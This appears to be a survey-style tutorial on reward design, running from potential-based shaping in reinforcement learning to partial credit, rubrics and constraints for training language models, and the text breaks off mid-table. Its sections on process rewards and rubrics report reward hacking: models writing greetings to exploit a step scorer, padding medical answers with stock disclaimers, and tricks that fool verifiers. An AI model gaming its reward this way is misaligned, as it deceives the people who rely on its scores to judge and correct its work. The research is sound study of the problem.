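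Wiewiora shows that this continues throughout training if both learners have the same experiences. They will also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choice depends only on the differences between Q-values, as it does in nearly all common methods. With a small table, the designer can therefore fill in the starting values instead of adding a reward. A neural network has no table to fill in, and Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous.

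A potential is thus a first guess at the value of each state, and a bad guess slows learning. Wiewiora warns that if the starting values are too low, the time a learner needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. In an environment without randomness, starting values that are too high avoid this problem, because every action the learner tries turns out worse than its estimate, so the learner moves on to actions it has not tried.

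By this standard, minus the distance is a risky potential for the track. It starts the Q-values between −3 and −1, while the true values of the best actions lie between 0.81 and 1. The robot then earns 0.9·(−3) + 3 = 0.3 for every step it stands still at distance 3. This does not change which policy is best, but a learner whose table starts at zero will at first give standing still a positive value and may repeat it until random exploration moves it on. If the designer adds 4 to the potential of every state except the goal, standing still at distance 3 earns −0.1 instead, and the best policy remains the same.

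### The last state of an attempt

The telescoping sum leaves γᴺΦ(s_N), the discounted potential of the state in which the attempt ends. If an attempt can end in several states, this term depends on what the robot did and can change the best policy.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the worthless state earns 900 and entering the valuable one earns 109. The learner therefore goes to the worthless state, even though the added reward follows the formula.

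Time limits cause the same problem less visibly, because any state can then be the last one. If attempts on the track stop after ten steps, a robot that ends at distance 1 earns 0.70 more than one that ends at distance 3, although neither reached the goal. The partial scores, which the designer meant as guidance, now reward near misses.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an attempt ends. The same state keeps its usual potential when the robot only passes through it. Cancelling the added reward on the last step is not enough, because the remainder then comes from the state before. Under Grześ's remedy, a robot that runs out of time at distance 3 receives an added reward of 3 on its final step. This brings its total back to the 3.00 that every unsuccessful policy gets, so the added reward is not a bonus for failing.

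### Advice that does not fit

People often have advice about what to do, whereas a potential describes where it is good to be. A later version of the method, by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, allows potentials for combinations of state and action, but advice can still be lost. In an example from Harutyunyan and colleagues, an expert wants to encourage an action in two states, without knowing whether it leads from one to the other, and so gives the action a potential of 1 in both. If the action does lead from one state to the other, and the learner then takes it again, the added reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the learner gets no extra reward for following the advice in the first state.

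Some advice about actions can be written as a potential. On the grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, "move right or down" becomes a potential that grows with the column and row numbers. This is harder for the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where sensible advice would be to push the cart in the direction the pole is leaning. If the learner gets a plain bonus for following this advice, it can earn the bonus only when the pole leans. A policy that keeps the pole perfectly upright is ideal for the task but earns no bonus, so the bonus encourages the learner to let the pole wobble.

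Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to convert any bonus into a potential automatically. Their learner trains a second table of values on the negative of the expert's bonus and uses that table as a potential that changes during training. Once the table settles, the added reward equals the expert's bonus on average. They claimed that the best policy stays the same if the table starts at zero. Their learner reached the goal on the grid faster than one without the bonus.

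Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof. Starting the table at zero does not guarantee that the goal stays the same, and bad advice can permanently leave the learner with a worse policy. The original experiments did not reveal this because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but in their tests good advice no longer sped up learning once the correction was applied.

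Their alternative keeps the advice out of the reward. The advice biases the learner's choice of actions at the start of training, then the bias fades to zero, so that by the end the learner's choices depend only on values learned from the task reward. In their experiments, this method sped up learning when the advice was good and still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading. Someone who has a rule of thumb but doesn't know how to write it as a potential is probably better off with this approach than with a bonus.

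### Choosing subgoals

A long task often has milestones, and the simplest way to use them is to reward the robot for reaching each one. But if the designer rewards the robot every time it reaches a doorway, for example, it can keep collecting rewards by walking in and out forever. Giving the reward only once per attempt prevents this, but the robot may then detour through a doorway it didn't need to use.

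A potential removes both problems. Klassen describes a second test by Ng and colleagues, a task with five stages in which the robot must collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a final square. If the whole task takes an estimated t steps and the robot has collected n flags, the potential is −t·(5 − n − 0.5)/5. It begins at −0.9t and rises by a fifth of t with each flag. The 0.5 is there because the robot is, on average, about halfway through its current stage. The state has to include the number of flags collected, which is the kind of memory a reward machine supplies.

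Good subgoals are places that the best routes have to pass through. In a building with several rooms, these are the doors. With a potential, a badly chosen subgoal wastes the learner's time by drawing it somewhere useless, but it doesn't change which policy is best. A plain bonus for reaching that subgoal can waste time in the same way and also change which policy is best.

### Rewards few enough to inspect

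A potential usually assigns a different number to nearly every state and action. Devidze objects that people cannot easily read or check such a reward. He wants rewards that are informative, leave the goal unchanged, and are nonzero in only a few states, which he calls *explicable* rewards.

Devidze's method assumes a teacher who already knows the task's best policies, so it can't be used for tasks that nobody has solved. But a teacher may well know them when the learner is a student in an educational game or a training simulator. He also has in mind designers who need to debug a reward or check that nobody has tampered with it.

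The teacher limits how many states can carry a reward, for example to five besides the goal, and the method chooses the states and the rewards. In each state, the right action must lead to more reward in the long run than every wrong one, by at least the gap between it and the best wrong action under the original reward. The method looks for the most informative rewards that meet this condition.

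To measure informativeness, Devidze asks how soon a mistake shows up in the rewards. Take a wrong action in some state and compare it with the right one, counting only the rewards from that step and the next h steps. The difference is the gap that the learner could notice within that time. The method compares it with the full gap, which is what the mistake costs in the original task when all later rewards count:

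informativeness = − sum of max(0, full gap − gap within h steps)

The sum runs over all states, all wrong actions and several values of h. Its maximum is zero, reached when the immediate reward for every wrong action reflects the full loss that action causes. The ideal potential achieves this. In the track example, stepping back from distance 2 immediately earned −0.171, the full loss from that mistake. A reward with few nonzero states usually scores below zero, and the method keeps the score as close to zero as possible.

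Once the states are fixed, a computer can efficiently find the best rewards for them by solving a standard optimisation problem. Trying every possible set of states would take too long, so the method adds one state at a time, always the one that raises the score most.

In one of Devidze's test environments, a robot has to cross four rooms on a grid of 49 squares, with four possible moves from each square. One time in ten, the robot makes a different move from the one it chose. The original reward is 10 for a single action at the goal and 0 everywhere else. A reward shaped with a potential could be nonzero for all 196 combinations of square and move. With a budget of five squares besides the goal, at most 24 combinations have a nonzero reward, few enough for a person to read through.

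Devidze gives up part of Ng and colleagues' guarantee to achieve this. Every policy that is best under the new reward is also best under the original, but some policies that were best under the original may no longer be. That rarely matters to someone who needs only one good policy. For large environments, the method groups similar states, designs a reward for the groups and copies it back to the individual states. The resulting policies are only close to the best, and how close depends on how well the groups fit the task.

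The rewards also stay the same throughout training, even though the learner's mistakes change. In Devidze's second method, the teacher observes the learner's current policy and redesigns the rewards as the policy improves. His third method needs no teacher. The learner adjusts its own added rewards during training and gets a bonus for exploring, so the method can be used on tasks nobody has solved yet.

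## Partial credit in training language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its state is the question plus everything it has written so far. Almost every state is new, so a designer cannot give each one a potential by hand. Most training therefore scores only the finished answer. If too few answers succeed, designers base partial credit on test results, reference answers or another model's ratings.

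### When every answer gets the same mark

Training on verified outcomes uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a verifier gives each a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics the verifier compares the final number with the known solution, and in programming it runs tests. The learning algorithm then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

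GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (mark − average mark of the group) / standard deviation of the group's marks

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer out of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer's advantage is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every mark equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

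Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that a group of eight answers contains a right one is 1 − 0.999⁸, so the model can learn from only about 0.8% of groups. Raising that share to half would take nearly 700 answers per group. If the model instead succeeds once in 10 attempts, 57% of groups of eight are useful.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on a simple task. Each model had to write a 14-word film quote about life and a box of chocolates, and earned a reward only if the whole quote appeared. Qwen2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), wrote the quote 3.5% of the time before training. It made little progress for 40 training steps, then learned to write the quote almost every time. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached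 only 10%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models, never wrote the quote in 10,000 attempts, before or after training.

Demonstrations helped here, as they do with robots. The researchers first trained a copy of each model on the quote, mixed with other film lines, until it wrote the quote between 8% and 43% of the time. After further training with the same all-or-nothing reward, every copy wrote the quote more than 92% of the time.

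### Closeness to a reference answer

Clay and colleagues also tried a reward based on *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the model's answer into the quote:

reward = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

The table gives the share of attempts in which each model, without practice on the quote, wrote it exactly:

| Model | Before training | After training on exact matches | After training on edit distance |
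|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The partial score helped the two models that started with a slim chance of success, but not the one that started with none. Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows. The last row suggests that edit distance, at least, helps only when the model already has some chance of success.

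The quote has 68 characters, so an answer with one wrong letter earns a reward of 0.985, and correcting the letter adds only 0.015. The copy of Qwen3-1.7B that had practised the quote produced the exact quote less often after training on edit distance than after training on exact matches. Clay and colleagues think this is probably because the difference in reward between the exact quote and a close approximation is too small.

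With this kind of reward, whoever supplies the reference answer decides the credit, and similar spelling is treated as a sign of similar quality. That works for a quote, but if the answer to an arithmetic problem is 117, then 118 is wrong despite being only one character away, and a correct program may share hardly a line with the reference program. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that some researchers compare the structure of the two programs instead. Such a reward can still mark down a correct program that uses a different method.

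### The share of tests passed

In programming, the obvious alternative to an all-or-nothing reward is to reward the model for the share of tests its code passes. The people who write the tests then determine how much credit a partial solution gets.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards and kept everything else the same. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems, with 16 answers per problem, and tested them on 403 others. For one model they repeated the comparison with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others. The table shows how often the trained models solved a test problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded:

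| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: share of tests | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

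In the first comparison, rewarding models for the share of tests they passed gave faster progress early in training, but the lead disappeared. With 403 test problems, a difference of a point or two in any one row could be chance. Still, the models trained on the share of tests passed did slightly worse over 16 attempts in all four rows.

The partial score provided more feedback. Among the groups whose marks were not all identical, 77.5% had at least three different marks. But the score often favored answers with worse methods. In one problem, the program had to find, for each cell of a grid, the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12,345. One answer multiplied the whole grid together and then divided by each cell in turn. It passed 84% of the tests and ran out of time on the rest because the numbers became enormous. Another answer was closer to the right method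 but passed fewer tests because of a bug.

Suppose four programs pass 84%, 30%, 10% and 0% of the tests. The one at 84% is slow, and the one at 10% is one bug away from being right. The average is 31%, so training makes the slow program more likely because it scored above the average, and the nearly right one less likely because it scored below.

To see how common this is, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems for which no answer in the group passed every test. They had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, sort the wrong answers into near misses and dead ends, such as programs that were too slow or fitted only the given tests. In 57.4% of the problems, training would have encouraged a dead end while discouraging a near miss. DeepSeek-R1 may have mislabeled some answers. But in a separate measurement that didn't depend on the labels, the researchers found that one training update hardly changed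 the probability of a program known to be correct.

Neither of two attempted fixes clearly beat using all-or-nothing marks throughout training. One gave harder tests more weight. The other used the share of tests passed for the first third of training, then switched to all-or-nothing marks.

A program that passes every test still earns the most under this reward, so the ideal policy is unchanged. But a policy that always writes the slow program earns 0.84, while one that writes a perfect program a third of the time and a useless one otherwise earns 0.33 on average. The second policy is much better by the task metric. A model that cannot yet solve the problem reliably therefore earns more by writing the slow program.

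*SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program credit before it passes any tests. A program scores 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints any output. The share of tests passed determines the remaining 0.4. These stages help a model that mostly writes programs that crash or print nothing. However, a program that prints "hello" for every input scores 0.6, while one that passes half the tests scores only 0.8.

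### Marks for each step

A solution to a mathematical problem can earn credit for its intermediate steps. Clay and colleagues tested this on one problem from the AIME, an American competition. The task was to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

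The researchers defined five milestones, from setting up the factors to subtracting the pair counted twice, and a 32-billion-parameter language model checked each solution for them. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A final answer of 117 earned 1, and 118, the result of not correcting for the double count, earned 0.6. The weights rise because a model given equal credit for each step might complete three steps and stop. The researchers also deducted points for repetition, since models often repeat early steps that earn credit.

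Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training on right-or-wrong marks raised this to 10.2%, and training on the milestones raised it to 92.2%. A copy that had practised the correct answer started at 26.6% and reached about 86% with either reward.

The researchers had trained a third copy to avoid the correct answer, and it never solved the problem under either reward. But its average score under the milestone reward rose to about 0.6, the most a solution can earn without the right final answer. Clay and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relearned the intermediate steps.

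The conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers knew the solution, wrote milestones for this one problem and tested the model on the same problem. Training on thousands of problems requires a way to score steps that nobody has listed in advance, usually a *process reward model*, a model trained to rate each step of a solution.

### Sum or minimum

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models, which score intermediate steps, early in the development of its R1 reasoning model and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* recounts the reasons given in the *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) paper. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and whether an intermediate step is correct is hard to judge. Using such a model also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026), and the model has to be retrained.

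According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to check the final answer and the format. It added learned rewards only in a later stage, which also covered tasks other than reasoning.

The milestone experiment avoids the first two difficulties because the researchers defined the steps by hand. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) address the third in *Stop Summation*, where they argue that the main fault lies in adding the step scores together.

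Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Suppose a solution has three planning steps that score 0.8 each, followed by two wrong calculations:

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Planning | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Planning | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
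| Calculation based on the mistake | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Training on the sum of the scores encourages the first two planning steps and discourages the calculations. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained this way learned to plan without ever solving the problem. Their alternative scores a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get nothing. Another planning step would add 0.8 to the sum but could not raise the minimum. In practice, they use a smooth approximation of the minimum, which multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores.

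Researchers trained a process reward model on solution steps that people had marked, then used its step scores to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed at training step 25, and its average accuracy on five test sets fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by training step 80. When they used the minimum score instead, the model reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on verified answers alone. Using the minimum also took only about 30% as many training steps as using verified answers alone to reach the same accuracy on one of the test sets.

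The minimum only delayed the gaming. At step 270, the share of right answers fell sharply while the step scores kept rising, and something similar happened in every run that relied on step scores alone. The model had learned to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its high score for the greeting could not take into account that no solution followed. The 49.3% comes from the best version saved during training, which a designer could not have identified from the step scores alone. On this evidence, DeepSeek was right that using learned step scores alone ends in gaming, but the scores can still be useful before then.

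Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of the five-point lead over verified answers alone comes from one set of 40 questions, and the lead on the other four sets averages 0.6 points. The combination also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points on the other two models.

These comparisons between rewards are more informative than the gains over the untrained models, which are weak evidence that a partial score works. Clay and colleagues, repeating an earlier result, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve at mathematics even with random numbers as rewards, if it trains on a narrow set of mathematical problems.

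### Rubrics marked by another model

Answers to many questions, such as requests for medical advice, can't be scored by checking a final number or running tests. For these, designers use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to that particular question. Another model identifies which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. The reward depends on both who wrote the rubric and which model applies it.

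In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions. A weak marking model gave credit for many criteria that the answers did not meet. The rubrics also caused problems with a strong marking model, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not.

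On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The rubrics partly explain this pattern, because 90.2% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or that something is absent. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble.

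During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains something" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion requiring the answer to recommend seeing a healthcare provider, which a model can meet by adding a stock disclaimer. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and did not change the rubrics to test the cause. They also trained only once in each setting, and the panel's models may share biases.

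Researchers have since proposed several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model cannot rely on the same criteria each time. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. Dropout cannot add a missing criterion, so *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubrics before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) criticizes the weighted sum and groups the criteria into dimensions that must hold jointly. Extra points in one dimension then do less to make up for a failure in another, as with Cheng and colleagues' minimum.

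### Are sparse rewards harder to game?

Yang and colleagues argue that every term a designer adds to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to game because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. The collapse under step scores and the padded medical answers both fit this claim. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a fixed rule verified the answers, while a learned model produced the step scores. The comparison therefore changes both the number of scores and the kind of judge.

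Other results help to separate the effect of the number of scores from that of the judge's reliability. The share of tests passed is a dense reward computed by fixed rules, and it guided the models poorly but left their final success rates about the same. A reward model trained on human preferences can give a whole answer just one score. *RubricArmor* notes in its review of earlier work that training too hard on such a score eventually makes answers worse according to a better judge. These results suggest that the judge's reliability matters at least as much as the number of scores, although none of the experiments varied the two independently.

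Sparse rewards from fixed rules have weaknesses too. Clay and colleagues had to add a length penalty to their all-or-nothing quote reward to stop models from rambling. One of Cheng and colleagues' runs combined verified answers with step scores twice the usual size. The verifier began to accept long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five steps. The researchers tried giving such answers no reward, but the model still repeated itself in ways their detector missed.

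A sparse reward also reinforces whichever route to success the model finds. If it finds an honest solution once in 1,000 attempts and a trick that fools the verifier once in 100, about ten of every eleven rewards go to the trick. Partial credit can improve those odds by making honest solutions more common, provided the trick does not also earn partial credit.

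## Setting penalties and limits

Designers also want to discourage some things, such as crashes, wasted time, broken vases and needlessly long answers. They usually do this with a penalty, a negative term in the training reward. But penalties and rewards are added together, so the learner may still choose the unwanted behaviour if it brings a large enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

### The price of a crash

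*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving example from Knox and MacGlashan to introduce the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's rankings match a person's. A car earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If it crashes on one trip in ten, its average return is 0.9·10 − 0.1·50 = 4, so driving scores higher than staying parked. In his lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox marks this ranking as a mismatch with what people want.

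For a crash risk of p, the calculation is:

average return from driving = (1 − p)·10 − p·50 = 10 − 60p

Driving beats parking whenever p is below one in six. A penalty of 50 looks severe next to a reward of 10, but it makes driving worthwhile for a car that crashes on every seventh trip. To find the penalty that matches an acceptable risk, set the average return to zero and solve:

penalty = 10·(1 − p)/p

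If the designer accepts no more than 1 crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty has to be 99,990, or about 100,000.

Published rewards come nowhere near this. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did a similar calculation for nine rewards from research papers. Seven of them gave a car that crashed halfway to its destination a higher return than one that stayed parked. This can easily happen when the car earns points for progress. If it gains 1 point on each of four stretches of road and loses 1 by crashing on the fifth, it still finishes with 3. The other two rewards preferred parking to a certain crash, but even the stricter one would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by the researchers' rough estimate. (One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't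 apply.)

An untrained car crashes often, so with a penalty of 100,000 its best choice is to stay parked, and it may never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that rises to its full value as the driving improves.

The penalty also makes the returns very noisy. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 trips contain no crash, in which case the average return is 10. A single crash would lower that average to −90. Some training methods limit this noise by clipping every reward to a fixed range, but clipping can undo the penalty. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. If the method clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision's reward becomes −1, and driving has a positive expected return at any collision risk below one half.

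### When failing saves time

A designer who wants the robot to hurry may subtract 1 on every step. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and lies 20 steps away, and a crash costs 5 and ends the attempt. Without discounting:

reaching the goal = −20 + 10 = −10

crashing on the first step = −1 − 5 = −6

The best policy is to crash immediately. Raising the crash penalty above 9 fixes this for a robot that starts 20 steps away, but the penalty would have to exceed 89 for one that starts 100 steps away.

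Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that penalties can encourage a learner to end an attempt early, while bonuses can encourage it to keep the attempt going. A time penalty adds the same negative constant to every step's reward. Knox points out that this is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. This guarantee doesn't apply when attempts end at success or failure, because trajectories then vary in length.

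Subtracting 1 per step is safe if reaching the goal is the only way to end the attempt, because the return then measures only the time taken. If the robot can also crash, the designer can subtract 1 for every step left when it crashes. With a limit of 50 steps, crashing at once returns −55. Or the designer can drop the time penalty and use discounting to encourage speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal on the twentieth step returns 8.3, and arriving later still returns more than crashing.

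### Stating a limit instead

A constraint states directly how much of something the designer will accept. In its simplest form, the problem becomes:

maximise the average return, subject to: average cost ≤ d

The cost measures the unwanted behaviour, and d is the limit. Roy and colleagues, working with the games company Ubisoft, set the cost to 1 on each step when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps on which it occurs, so a designer can write "on lava for at most 1% of steps" without working out how large the penalty for a step on lava should be.

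The *Lagrangian method* works out that cost during training. It combines the two parts into one quantity:

average return − λ·(average cost − d)

The penalty weight λ (lambda) is never negative. Training alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy, subtracting λ from the reward whenever the unwanted behaviour occurs. It then measures how often the behaviour still occurs and adjusts the weight:

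new λ = max(0, λ + η·(average cost − d))

Here η (eta) is a step size that the designer chooses. With a limit of 1%, a step size of 10 and a weight that starts at zero, three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Steps on lava | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 10·(0.21 − 0.01) = +2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 6% | 10·(0.06 − 0.01) = +0.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 10·(0.005 − 0.01) = −0.05 | 2.45 |

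At first the policy doesn't avoid the lava, because stepping on it carries no penalty. The penalty weight rises while the policy spends more time on lava than the limit allows, and falls slightly once it spends less. If all goes well, the weight settles at a value that keeps the policy within the limit. Stepping on lava is still penalized, but training finds the size of the penalty from the limit the designer chose.

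### Weights or limits

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should use limits for requirements and reserve fixed weights for preferences. A limit is in units people understand, so anyone can check whether the system meets it, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

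Sometimes no fixed weight gives the result the designer wants. Suppose a robot can take one of three routes, and the designer wants the most reward with at most 5% of steps on lava:

| Route | Task reward | Steps on lava |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 10% |
| Middle | 4 | 5% |
| Long | 0 | 0% |

The middle route is the best one within the limit. If each percentage point of lava carries a penalty of w, the middle route scores higher than the long one only when w is below 0.8, and higher than the short one only when w is above 1.2, so no weight makes it score higher than both.

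The basic Lagrangian method has trouble here too. When λ sets the penalty for each percentage point above 1, the policy switches to the long route. λ then falls until the policy switches back. Ramirez and colleagues describe a similar problem on which the basic method fails to converge, and they solve it by damping changes in λ.

A limit on an average also lets some attempts exceed it, which the designer may not expect. A robot that takes the short route half the time and the long route otherwise averages 5% on lava and earns 5, more than the middle route. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy under a constraint may have to act at random in this way. If every attempt must stay under 5%, the designer has to limit the share of attempts that exceed 5%, not the average.

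Roy and colleagues also tested how hard it is to find good weights. A simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, in every combination, with a separate training run for each:

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
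|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

They then used limits with the Lagrangian method, which handled each requirement well on its own. But when they set five limits at once, the character obeyed them all and never learned to reach the goal. Adding a sixth limit, which required the character to reach the goal in at least 99% of attempts, solved the problem. The best version also used the weight on that sixth limit to strengthen the dense reward for approaching the goal.

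The comparison favours limits, but it is uneven. Each run with five limits lasted 10 million steps, against 3 million for each run in the weight search, and the researchers had to add the success limit to make the method work. An experienced engineer would also search more cleverly than by trying every combination. Still, the 343 failed runs in the weight search used about a billion steps in total.

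Ramirez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a classification task without reinforcement learning. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried for the Lagrangian method did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

Limits can also be impossible to meet. When Roy and colleagues required the character never to touch the ground, the weight kept growing until training collapsed. Rescaling the weights so they always add up to 1 prevented the collapse. Ramirez and colleagues point out that endless growth in a weight is a useful sign that the limit may be out of reach.

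Fixed weights are simpler and often good enough, and they suit goals with no natural threshold, such as a smoother ride. The Lagrangian method lets the policy exceed the limit while it learns, which is fine in a simulator but may not be on a real road. Neither approach guarantees that behaviour seen in training will carry over to new situations.

### Penalising side effects

So far the designer has named each thing to avoid. But a robot that carries suitcases could damage a house in more ways than anyone can list, and anything the reward leaves out counts for nothing. Some researchers therefore propose penalising the robot for changing the world at all, beyond what the task requires. Because the world also changes without the robot, they need a *baseline*, a description of what would have happened otherwise:

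reward at step t = task reward − β·d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the actual state of the world, bₜ is its state at the same moment under the baseline, d measures how different the two are, and β (beta) is the penalty weight. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list several ways to measure impact in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, including whether a change is irreversible and how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve other goals, which is called attainable utility preservation.

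The simplest baseline is the world as it was at the start, but then the robot is also penalized for changes that other people make. If someone eats lunch, the robot loses reward because the food is gone, so it has a reason to stop them. A better baseline is the world as it would have been if the robot had done nothing.

That baseline has a well-known failure called *offsetting*. A robot earns 10 points for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 20 steps remain after the vase would have fallen, the robot scores 10 − 20 = −10 for leaving the vase safely on a table. It can keep nearly all of its 10 points by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

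The designer can instead compare each action with doing nothing on that step alone. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no reason to break it. But the robot also has no reason to close a door it opened earlier, because leaving it open is now the baseline. Knox and colleagues warn that impact penalties may share the problems of reward shaping, since both can change which behaviour is best.

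### Shorter answers from language models

Language models trained on verified answers often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which costs time and money. A common remedy, described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), deducts a small amount per token from correct answers and gives wrong answers 0:

reward = 1 − c·(number of tokens) if the answer is right, and 0 otherwise

The constant c is small so that being right matters more than being brief. But GRPO, the algorithm that compares answers within a group, can undo this. Suppose a group contains two right answers, of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. If c is 0.00001, they score 0.99 and 0.97. GRPO rescales these scores to advantages of +1 and −1, the same as a right and a wrong answer would get. So when every answer is right, training favours brevity as strongly as it would otherwise favour correctness, however small c is. *Think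 Dense, Not Long* reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often makes models perform worse.

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead used the Lagrangian method, with a limit on the average number of tokens. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. Answers over the target length lose λ times the fraction by which they exceed it, so with a λ of 0.2, a right answer of twice the target length scores 0.8. Answers under the target get no bonus, because a bonus could teach the model to write too little. Scores can't go below −1, so wrong answers lose nothing more for being long.

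They compared this adaptive penalty with a fixed one on two models. The table shows average results on four sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Model and target | Penalty | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | none | 33.1% | 15,727 |
| Target 4,000 | fixed | 31.5% | 6,635 |
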